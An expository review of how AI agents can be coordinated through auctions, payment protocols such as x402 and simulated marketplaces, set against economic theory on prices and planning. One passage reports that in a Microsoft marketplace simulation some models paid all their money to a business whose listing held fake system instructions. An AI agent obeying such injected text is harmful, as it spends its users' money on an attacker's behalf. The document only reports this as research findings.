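Qi and colleagues report that on MATH, the economy raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B agents from 15.9% to a mean of 43.9%, eight points below the 51.9% of a single agent using the same model. Their headline figure of 57.0% is from the best run. The single-agent score is an officially published figure rather than a result from the same experiment. On average, the economy closed about three-quarters of the gap between its untrained agents and the single agent, which was free to write long answers.

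The results are better in the other areas, but the tests are small. The financial test has 20 questions, so the economy's mean lead over the single agent is one and a half questions. The cloud result is the most striking. The economy's mean cost over three attempts was 28% lower than the coding agent's, even though the coding agent ran for ten times as many rounds. Simply running a group of agents repeatedly and keeping the best result gave a cost of 999.

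Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time in the financial test:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by less than one question out of 20, while removing either source of new agents lowered it by four or five. Replacing agents therefore seems to matter much more than bidding for turns, although the payments help decide which agents survive. On MATH, charging ten times the rent or changing the size of the rewards lowered the mean by two to five points.

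The order of work changed without anyone rewriting it. Early in training, a physics question took ten turns, in which agents looked up background, planned, calculated and checked one another's work several times. Later, a question about protein purification took only three turns, with one agent planning, one calculating and one writing the answer. Fourteen agents were available, but by then the calculating agents' prompts included many of the checks that separate agents had made earlier. The designers still chose the initial roles and allowed only answer-writing agents to finish the task.

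Specialists also competed successfully with a generalist. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to all four financial research tools, its group grew briefly and then fell back to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each.

During testing, however, no money changes hands, no agents enter or leave, and bids stay as they were at the end of training. The auction then works as a priority list, in which the highest bidder among the agents that wake up takes the turn. The bids reflect what earned money on earlier tasks, so the only new information about the current task comes from the agents' decisions to wake up.

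### Rivals instead of clones

Independent owners have no reason to supply the clones that the 2020 proof needs. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, published in October 2026, points out that an agent bidding against its own clone pays exactly what a task is worth to it, so it gains nothing by taking part. The researchers therefore tested whether ordinary rivals, with different costs, prompts or data, provide enough competition.

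In their system, agents do set their own bids. Each agent uses a language model to do the work and a small neural network to bid. The network learns from past sales what a task is worth and, under first-price rules, how far below that amount to bid.

The first simulation was a translation market with a reward of $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent per language pair, the market collapsed in the same way as the three-agent chain. Buyers without rivals bid almost nothing, and their suppliers went bankrupt. Those suppliers had been buyers too, so the agents before them lost customers. When winners paid the second-highest bid but sellers received the winner's full bid, the platform had to cover the difference, which was $0.88 on one sale.

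Adding rivals with slightly different costs restored the market. Agents had to bid more, money reached the start of the chain, and work took the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, for $0.04. With two agents per language pair, only two of the four bidding methods worked reliably. Agents using one of the other methods lost about half the auctions they could have won, because they bid at random around their estimate of the amount needed to win. With four agents per pair, all four methods worked.

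The researchers then built a News Market, where agents answer questions about 1,000 invented scandals. The facts are spread over four collections: encyclopedia entries, technical papers, news reports and social media posts. Two competing agents search each collection, and other agents write the final answer. Finding one fact often reveals what to look for next, such as the name of a company or a study.

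| System | Questions answered correctly | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent | 48.4% | 0.035¢ |
| Market of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents | 73.4% | 0.102¢ |
| One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 78.8% | 1.060¢ |

The market came within about five points of the stronger model at a tenth of the cost, though it cost three times as much as the weaker model working alone. Some of its 25-point lead over the weaker model may come from practice, because the market's score covers the last 100 rounds of training, while the single agents worked from written instructions and had no training on the task.

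The result also depends heavily on how agents learn to bid. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the market answered only 40.0% of the questions, fewer than the same model working alone. PPO compared each profit with earlier profits from easier auctions. Once competition had reduced profits, even a winning bid could be treated as a mistake, so agents bid too little.

PPO did work in a test on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths problems. Agents bid to write, check or revise a solution, while another agent bids to submit it as it stands, and work stops when that agent bids the most. This market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions each. An orchestrator that decided when to revise solved 72.6% with 0.24 revisions, and always revising twice solved 71.8%. The market's lead over the orchestrator is statistically significant but small, and here too the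 market was trained while the orchestrator was only prompted.

### Speed and central control

The markets in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* are less decentralised than they look, because all three tests with language models rely on a central assessor. The assessor, itself a language model, reads the work so far and produces scores that feed into the bids. In the News Market, it rates from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be at the next step, and the agents' bidding networks turn these ratings into prices. It is prompted to give the answer-writing agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts have been found, and to give high scores to agents that can find them, so most of the plan for the task is set centrally.

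The assessor is also expensive. It accounts for nearly half the cost of the News Market. In the third test, HotpotQA, where agents combine facts from different paragraphs to answer a question, it accounts for about 94% of the cost. The market answered 85.0% of those questions, compared with 84.8% for a single agent using the same model, but cost about eight times as much.

*Economy of Minds* has no central assessor, so on each turn every agent has to read the current state and decide whether to wake up. With 14 agents and three turns, the protein question could take up to 42 decisions for three pieces of work. The physics question, with 12 agents and ten turns, could take up to 120. The agents can make each turn's decisions at the same time, which reduces the delay but not the total computing.

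All these chains let only one agent work on a task at a time. Suppose a task requires reading ten documents, and each takes a minute. An orchestrator can give them to ten agents and have the results in about a minute, while a chain needs at least ten minutes, plus the time for ten auctions. A large population can still run many chains at once, but only on separate tasks.

This restriction would be hard to lift, because single ownership makes the payments informative. If several agents worked at once, they would have to divide the reward, which is where Baum and Durdanovic think Holland's system went wrong. Suppose A and B each produce half of an answer, and C would pay $0.80 for both halves but nothing for one. Each seller could hold out for most of the $0.80, so the price would be a poor measure of what either half contributed. This is the complementarity problem again. A chain avoids it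 by making the agents take turns, which is slower whenever parts of the task could have been done at the same time.

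## Agent marketplaces and machine payments in use

The auctions and chains in the previous sections ran inside research systems, where one team wrote the rules and the money was usually a number in a file. Agents with different owners also need ways to find one another and money that both sides accept. Software already makes millions of small payments a month, and Microsoft and Anthropic have each tested a marketplace in which AI agents trade on people's behalf.

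### A proposal for agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if someone designs it for a purpose, and emergent if it develops on its own as people adopt agents. Permeability is how strongly the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other.

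In an emergent and fully permeable economy, agents take part in ordinary commerce. Tomašev and colleagues expect such an economy to arise by default but would prefer more deliberate design, partly to keep a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading to everyone else. A separate currency for agents would give some protection if regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money. Complete separation would make the economy useless, because agents work for people and have to deal with ordinary businesses. No single company can choose the degree of separation, because it depends on what the others do.

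In one example, two AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for payment in the agents' currency, which it can then spend on a request that matters more to its user. As in Hayek's tin example, neither needs to know the other's reasons.

But a bid also reflects how much money the bidder has. To deal with this, Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of agent currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority slots. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. Ana's agent buys a priority slot for 70 and keeps 30, while Ben's buys access to a dataset for 40 and keeps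 60. The result passes the test if Ana wouldn't rather have the dataset and 60 credits, and Ben wouldn't rather have the slot and 30.

Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. If Ana's agent pays 95 credits for a slot it could have won for 70, she may well envy Ben. People without agents get nothing from the auction unless someone provides for them separately. A person could also fraudulently collect ten budgets by registering ten agents under ten names. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another.

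They also propose "mission economies", in which agents earn currency for progress towards a public goal such as reducing plastic pollution. Only this part of the proposal would have agents pursue a shared goal, and that goal comes from outside the market, ideally from a democratic process. Payments then have to match progress towards the goal closely. If agents earned credits for every tonne of plastic they collected, an agent could pay someone to dump plastic and then collect it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that mission-oriented policies have not yet produced results in many of the areas where people have proposed them. Critics say that such policies favour particular organisations in advance and overlook side effects.

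Engineers have built some of the groundwork. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools and data. Public registries give agents permanent identities, but *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) finds that the registries' reputation system gets little use despite large numbers of registrations. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary work on auctions, such as Agent Exchange, a platform modelled on the split-second auctions that sell online advertising. Mission economies and equal-budget auctions across a whole agent economy remain proposals. The most widely adopted payment systems use ordinary dollars or tokens tied to the dollar, so the agent economy has been permeable so far, as Tomašev and colleagues expected.

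### How one machine payment works

The most widely used payment protocol for agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the designers of the web reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that nobody built. Suppose an agent wants to buy a web search for 3 cents:

1. The agent sends an ordinary request to the search company's server.
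2. The server replies with code 402, a price, an address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation to transfer 3 cents, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, which is a service that handles the blockchain side of the payment, checks the authorisation and submits the transfer. It also pays the network fee.
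5. The server sends the search results.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and no person approves the purchase. The signed authorisation fixes the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't send the money elsewhere. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the money moves in USDC, a token whose issuer keeps its value at one dollar.

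A card payment involves more parties. The seller's bank sends a request through the card network to the buyer's bank, which approves or refuses it within seconds. The banks usually move the money a day or more later. When the buyer is an agent, the seller also needs evidence that a person allowed the purchase. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol, which provides this evidence through digitally signed "mandates", with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Mastercard also has its own system for payments between agents, Agent Pay for Machines, which it presented in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026).

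Cards are expensive for tiny purchases. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum card fee at $0.30, ten times the price of the 3-cent search. Settling the same payment on Base, the network that carries much of x402's traffic, costs less than a cent, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The transfer normally takes seconds.

The fixed fee matters much less if many purchases share one payment. A thousand searches at 3 cents each cost $30, so a $0.30 fee adds only 1%. Stripe and Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026 with contributions from Visa. According to Dune's *Agentic payments*, the protocol lets an agent pay on the blockchain for each request or open a session. In a session, the agent locks money in escrow, the service meters the agent's usage, and the two sides settle on the blockchain afterwards. This works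 well for an agent that uses one service heavily. An agent that wants a single search from each of a thousand sellers would need a thousand sessions, so it gains more from low fees on individual payments.

Cheap automatic payments also remove some protection. A cardholder can dispute a charge, but a completed blockchain transfer has no built-in way to get the money back if the search results are useless. Hodge adds that x402 gives a person no chance to confirm or hold a payment. Fraud controls designed for people also work badly, because the payments are too small to trigger limits on value and so frequent that they exceed almost any limit on number.

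### What the payment counts measure

*Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September 2026, up from a total of about 1,500 in mid-2025. According to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the firm also found that more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents, and that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier.

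These patterns suggest that developers now use the wallets for regular work, but they don't show that AI agents control the wallets. A simple script that buys the same weather report every hour would also start spending quickly and need regular deposits. An ordinary program could also make the kinds of purchases that FintecDaily reports. The largest category was AI models' answers, at perhaps 2 cents for a question or 8 cents for a piece of code, followed by data and search.

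Chainalysis's counts show growth slowing, although its head of research told Grigera Naón that growth would probably be exponential. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that payments on Base passed 100 million within about three quarters and that growth then moderated. The September total is only about 38 million higher.

Other counts cover different networks and periods, and some leave out suspicious payments. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses an adjusted figure, and OpenZeppelin quotes a count by the investment firm Keyrock.

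| Source | What it covers | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| FintecDaily | x402 on all networks to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | About 30 cents |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| OpenZeppelin, quoting Keyrock | Agent payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
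| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | x402 on Base over 30 days | About 11.6 million | $0.64 million | 5.5 cents |

Even the largest total is tiny for a payment system. If most payments are below 10 cents but the average is 26 or 30 cents, a minority of larger payments must account for most of the money. The main users of x402 by number of payments can therefore be very different from the main users by amount spent.

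Hodge tried to work out how much of the $52.7 million came from AI agents. He first removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This cut the total by about half, leaving $25.62 million that looked like real commerce. He then applied two tests for agents. Under the looser test, a payer counted as an agent if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer had either registered as an agent or paid more than one seller.

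Of the $25.62 million, about $150,000 (0.6%) passed the strict test and $1.9 million (7.5%) passed the loose one. That is at most 3.6% of all the money that moved through x402. Hodge estimates that agents currently spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. In late 2025, much of the money went into speculation, apparently including the creation of meme tokens. In the first half of 2026, most of it went through a single payment contract.

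Hodge has good reason to say that the total number of payments does not measure agents' activity. The facilitator pays the network fee, so someone can inflate the count at almost no cost by sending a cent back and forth between two of their own addresses. The 7.5% figure is less reliable as an upper limit. Both tests require payments to vary in size, so an agent that buys the same 1-cent search every time counts as a script. Hodge acknowledges that many of today's agents may buy this way. The tests can also err in the other direction, because a script can easily make payments of different sizes. The true share could therefore be above 7.5%, and blockchain records alone are not enough to determine it.

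### Two marketplace experiments

Payment records are weak evidence of whether agents find good deals. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents represented customers, and others represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Customers' agents could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

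Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. An order missing any of these was worth nothing, and a complete order was worth twice the average price of its items. For example, if the items cost $15 on average, a customer who paid $14 for a complete order worth $30 gained $16. A customer who wanted parking and paid $14 for an order without it lost the $14. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

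When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare, which indicates that they could ask the right questions and compare a few good options. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries and work through pages of results. The leading commercial models still beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu but ignored the extras.

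Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its score. The number of customers and businesses stayed the same, so these results don't show what happens when more agents join. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't lead to better choices.

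The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. This weakens price competition, because a contractor that cuts its price gains little unless it also replies first. The GPT-5.4 traders in Struski and colleagues' double auction made the opposite mistake by holding out for a slightly better price until time ran out. A marketplace could prevent early acceptance by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together, as a sealed-bid auction does.

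Some agents also acted on false claims. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business whose description contained fake system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

Anthropic tested an agent marketplace with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that in December 2025 its Claude model interviewed employees about belongings they might sell and things they might like to buy. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* adds that 69 employees took part, that Claude also asked about target prices and negotiating style, and that the market ran in the messaging app Slack. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and haggled, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a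 bag of ping-pong balls.

The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Participants liked the experiment, and some said they would pay for such a service. The deals show that agents can complete real trades for people who have told them what they want. The quality of the deals is harder to judge, because the number of deals doesn't show how many worthwhile trades the agents missed or whether the employees would have done better themselves.

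Project Deal, which gave each participating employee $100, also comes closer than any of the payment systems to the equal budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose. However, its agents bargained instead of bidding in an auction, and some employees had more valuable things to sell. In a parallel experiment, people represented by stronger models got better results, so equal budgets don't give people equal bargaining power if some have better agents. Tomašev and colleagues had warned of this, citing earlier research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

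### Posted prices and price signals

In most x402 purchases, the seller seems to set a fixed price, which the buyer either pays or declines. Fixed prices still help coordinate agents to some extent. For example, an agent with a budget of $1 can send easy questions to a 2-cent model and save an 8-cent model for hard ones. But agents can't tell from a fixed price when a service has become scarce.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a minute and 400 agents want to use it. An answer is worth 10 cents to 100 of them and 2 cents to the other 300. At a fixed price of 1 cent, all 400 send requests. If the server answers them in random order, it serves only about 25 of the 100 agents that value an answer most. If it raises the price to 3 cents, the other 300 drop out and it can serve all 100. An x402 server could raise its price immediately, because it quotes a price in reply to each request.

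It is unclear how many sellers change their prices this way. The blockchain records completed payments but not the quotes that agents turned down, and those refusals free up capacity when a price rises. Hodge's finding that few payers passed the test for varied payments suggests that most pay the same price repeatedly. But varied payments wouldn't prove that prices respond to demand, because a model priced by the token costs more for a long answer even if its price per token never changes.

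The two marketplace experiments provide little evidence on this point. Bansal and colleagues studied a static market in which neither side had to learn from earlier orders, so they couldn't observe prices rising at popular restaurants. In Project Deal, agents bargained over the prices of second-hand goods, many of them one of a kind. Other agents can learn little about what to do from a high price for one snowboard unless somebody else has a snowboard to sell.

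One price in x402 that does follow demand is Base's network fee, which rises when blocks fill up, under a version of Ethereum's fee rule. But the facilitator pays that fee, so an agent sees the same 3-cent price whether the network is busy or idle. If facilitators passed the fee on, an agent would have a reason to postpone non-urgent searches until the network was less busy.

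## When a central planner coordinates better than prices

A company that owns its AI agents doesn't have to use prices. An orchestrator can tell each agent what to do, much as managers direct employees. Instructions work better than prices when the agents' actions are worth little unless they fit together exactly, or when the orchestrator can learn what the agents know in time to use it.

### The cost of using prices

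Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He pointed out that a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it, not because relative prices changed. He argued that firms exist because using prices is costly, since buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. Such a contract is especially useful when the employer can't yet say what work it will need.

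An operator that needs a website maintained is in the same position, because it doesn't know which pages will break. Suppose a typical repair costs 2 cents in computing, and auctioning it costs another 3 cents because several agents have to read the request. The auction would cost more than it could save, even if the winning agent did the repair for free. The operator does better to keep one agent on hand and give it instructions.

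Coase saw a limit to how much one firm should run, because he expected the cost of organising and the number of mistakes to rise as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands only until directing one more transaction costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. He added that firms, unlike national planning, arise voluntarily where they are the more efficient method.

*Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) compares the effort people waste on haggling in a market with the effort they waste on swaying decision-makers in an organisation. AI orchestrators can also be swayed. Liu and colleagues nearly doubled one agent's share of the work by inserting a single preference.

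### Setting amounts instead of prices

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out when a planner should set a price and when it should order a quantity. If the planner knew all the costs and benefits, either method would give the same result. When it is unsure of the producer's costs, a fixed price leads the producer to make less if costs turn out high and more if they turn out low, which saves money but makes the quantity unpredictable. A fixed order makes the quantity certain, but producing it may be too expensive.

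For small errors, the average advantage of a price over an order is approximately

σ² × (C − B) / (2C²).

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of one more unit, C is how fast that cost rises with output, and B is how fast the value of one more unit falls. Prices are better if C is larger than B, and orders are better if B is larger.

Suppose an orchestrator needs batches of test data from an agent. Each batch costs $1 more to make than the one before, and every batch costs either $1 more or $1 less than estimated. If the orchestrator offers a fixed price per batch, the agent makes one batch fewer when costs are high and one more when they are low, which saves 50 cents on average compared with ordering a fixed number. But varying the number of batches also lowers their average value to the orchestrator. If each extra batch is worth 50 cents less than the one before,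 this loss is 25 cents, so the fixed price does 25 cents better than the fixed order. If each is worth $4 less, the loss is $2, and the fixed order does $1.50 better.

The value of an extra unit falls steeply when other work depends on a particular amount. Weitzman's example is a factory's supply of specialised ball bearings. If there are too few, machines and materials stand idle all along the production line, while any extra bearings go into storage. He also imagined an emergency rescue that requires a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is wasteful, because some airlines could fly more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight avoids that waste, but nobody knows how many planes will turn up, and too few would be a disaster.

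A planner could also assign amounts and let the producers trade them. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that this is never the best of the three methods when the goods are complements. For example, an operator might order ten website front ends and ten matching back ends. Agents that trade these orders could end up delivering fifteen front ends and five back ends, enough for only five working websites.

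Weitzman gave little weight to the argument that prices need fewer messages. Setting the right price takes the same knowledge of costs and benefits as setting the right quantity, and he thought the number of messages mattered only in a procedure with many small steps. He also observed that private companies almost never use prices to allocate resources internally, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it and gone back to ordinary planning. As he admitted, companies may exist precisely to do work that prices handle badly, so their use of planning doesn't prove that it is better elsewhere.

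The choice between prices and orders matters less if the planner can revise its instructions continually and the producer responds at once. AI agents come closer to this than factories do, but an agent in the middle of an hour-long job has to rely on the last price or order it received.

### Ten agents that must act in the same minute

Suppose ten agents each run one part of an online service, and an update fails unless they all switch to the new version in the same minute. Each agent independently has a 0.95 probability of switching on time. The probability that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the update fails about four times in ten even though each agent is fairly reliable.

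In their textbook *Economics, Organization and Management* (1992), Milgrom and Roberts describe a class of problems like this one. In these problems, the planner already knows a lot about what a good solution looks like, and failing to coordinate does more harm than following a slightly wrong plan. Here, it makes little difference whether the agents switch at 12:05 or 12:07, as long as they all choose the same minute.

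Prices are a clumsy way to get ten agents to choose the same minute. If 12:05 and 12:07 cost the same and each agent picks one at random, all ten pick the same minute only once in 512 attempts on average. The operator could make 12:07 more expensive so that everyone chooses 12:05, but then the operator has chosen the minute and the price only conveys that choice. Milgrom wrote in a summary of a research project that firms and whole societies can get stuck in such coordination failures, and that strong complementarities can sometimes make a more centralised solution possible.

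An orchestrator that only announces the time also succeeds just 60% of the time, because the announcement doesn't make the agents punctual. It can improve the odds by waiting until all ten report that they are ready, or by preparing spare agents. If a spare can replace any late agent, one spare raises the chance of success to about 90%, and two raise it to 98%.

Suppose a successful update is worth $100, preparing an agent costs $5, and reserving a processor for it costs another $1 and raises the agent's chance of being on time to 0.99.

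| Arrangement | Total cost | Chance of success | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents | $50 | 59.9% | $9.87 |
| Ten agents with reserved processors | $60 | 90.4% | $30.44 |
| Ten agents and one spare | $55 | 89.8% | $34.81 |
| Ten agents and two spares | $60 | 98.0% | $38.04 |

A company that owns all the agents gets the whole $100, so it has an incentive to pay for two spares. Ten independent agents that each receive $10 for a success lack that incentive, because an agent that paid $5 for a spare would raise its own expected income by only about $3.

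### How a market could organise the same job

The customer could auction the whole job as a package. A contractor bids to supply all ten agents and receives the $100 only if the update succeeds. The customer no longer risks paying for nine agents without getting the tenth, and the contractor has the same reason as an orchestrator to add spares. But the contractor then has to direct the agents, so the job still has a central planner, chosen by auction.

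Package bids are also hard to handle when agents could form many different teams, because the number of prices can grow exponentially, as Nisan and Segal proved. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents will make some demanding market designs practical. For example, few labour markets use matching methods that require people to rank a long list of options, but an AI agent could produce the ranking from a written description of what the person wants. Agents might value packages in the same way, but the auctioneer would still have to find the best combination of bids.

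If no contractor comes forward, agents with different owners may refuse to prepare because each fears that another will drop out. A contract that binds only if all ten sign removes this risk, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to sign promptly. To address this, Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract in 1998, under which the organiser pays the signers a small sum if too few people sign.

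Suppose the organiser promises to pay each agent that signs $1 if fewer than ten sign. Signing is then the better choice for each agent, whatever the others do. If the other nine sign, an agent gains by signing too, because its share of the reward is worth $5.99 on average and preparing costs $5. If any of the others refuse, an agent that signs collects the dollar.

The organiser risks up to $9, and everyone has to wait for the last signature or the deadline. An agent that nobody can replace may also hold out for a larger share. An owner who controls several of the ten agents could sign with all but one of them and collect the payments. The contract only ensures that all ten agents take part, so the update still fails 40% of the time.

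Penalties for lateness deal with that directly. If one agent reserves a processor for $1 while the others don't, the group's chance of success rises by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $2.52. The agent gets a tenth of that, about 25 cents, so it won't spend the dollar. With a $20 penalty for being late, reserving the processor also saves the agent 80 cents in expected penalties, because it cuts the agent's risk of lateness from 5% to 1%. The agent then gains about $1.05 in total, slightly more than the $1 cost.

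The penalty works only if someone can establish which agent was late and whether it was at fault, since a slow network may have delayed it. The agents also need deposits to cover the penalty, and they will charge more for taking the risk. An agent that overestimates how often it will be on time will charge too little, and the models in MarketBench similarly misjudged their chances of success. A company with its own agents can avoid these problems by reserving the processors directly.

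### Moving local knowledge to the centre

A planner can choose the right minute without knowing much about the agents. Most plans require more local knowledge, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people who have it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model of ownership to ask when his argument still holds.

In the basic version, a headquarters and two managers run two cafes. All three put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then bargain over the proceeds, and each receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join the business. Owning a cafe strengthens a party's bargaining position, which gives that party more reason to make an effort.

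Two numbers describe the business. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as much a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafes together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value, from 0 to 1, that a manager with a cafe can realise without headquarters.

The comparison then takes three steps:

- In one of the six possible orders, a manager joins headquarters before the other manager does. The manager's effort counts λ times if headquarters owns both cafes, and once if the managers own them.
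- In three orders, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. The effort then counts α times if the manager owns the cafe, and nothing if headquarters does.
- In the other two orders, the manager arrives last. All the parties and both cafes are then present, so ownership makes no difference.

Central ownership therefore gives the managers more reason to make an effort if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

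λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafes, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If managers could realise a fifth of the value alone, λ would have to be above 1.6, and if they could realise half, above 2.5. Central ownership can also produce more at lower values of λ, for example if headquarters' own effort is especially productive.

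The result reverses when managers can't pass on what they know. If headquarters owns a cafe whose customers only the manager understands, it gains nothing, and the manager has less reason to learn about them. The managers should therefore own the cafes, as Hayek's argument suggests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim that AI increasingly turns such knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy, in which case the condition above applies again.

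Their examples come from shops. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store stocked. These cases show that a company can move some local knowledge to the centre, but selling biscuits is fairly predictable.

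Headquarters also has to be able to process the knowledge. With N managers and enough capacity to coordinate K of their businesses, the condition for similar managers becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a thousand managers and α = 0.2, λ must exceed 1.2 if headquarters can handle all of them, 2.4 if it can handle half, and 12 if it can handle only a hundred.

Research on companies gives the model mixed support. Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, studied managers at a large retailer. More volatile local conditions went with more local control where units had little need to coordinate, but with more central control where they had to coordinate closely. The second result is hard to explain if fast-changing local knowledge always favours leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

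*When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) uses a theoretical model to reach a different conclusion. In the model, managers know their local conditions but may misreport them. As coordination becomes more important, managers communicate better with one another and worse with headquarters, so local control can work better than central control even when coordination is very important. Agents with different owners could behave like these managers, but misreporting is less of a problem for a company that can read its own agents' logs.

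AI agents also fit Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model imperfectly, because it relies on ownership to motivate managers. Copies of an AI that belong to one company don't need ownership to make an effort, so the model's main argument for local control disappears. The outcome then depends on how much coordination is worth and how much the planner can process. Nobody has measured λ for a team of AI agents, and the existing contests between markets and orchestrators are too small to substitute for that measurement.

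### What copies of one model know

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They differ in their context (the text they are working with), tools and saved memories. Nearly all of this is in files, which one agent can send to another in a moment.

It is harder for a planner to read all of the agents' context. Suppose a thousand agents each have 50,000 tokens of context, or 50 million in total. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, models in 2025 could read at most a million tokens at once. A planner with that limit could read the full context of only 20 agents at a time. With α = 0.2, the condition above would then require a λ of more than 60.

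The planner could ask every agent for a 1,000-token summary and fit them all in, but that would discard 98% of the text, and Hayek's objection to statistics would apply. A planner that can search the logs for particular facts does better, as long as it knows what to look for. Agents may also have to act before the planner's reply could arrive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that decisions should stay local in such cases, such as with robots on Mars.

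Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon that copies will grow more different from one another because of their prompts, searches and memories. He expects markets to become necessary once models learn continually from experience.

Agents' contexts do diverge, but that doesn't make markets necessary, because even completely different contexts can be easy to copy. The case for markets is stronger when the contexts contain too much text for a planner to read, change too quickly, or belong to companies that won't share them. Continual learning would add another obstacle, because an agent's experience would then be in its weights, which a planner can copy but can't simply read. The planner could still ask the agent questions or let it decide.

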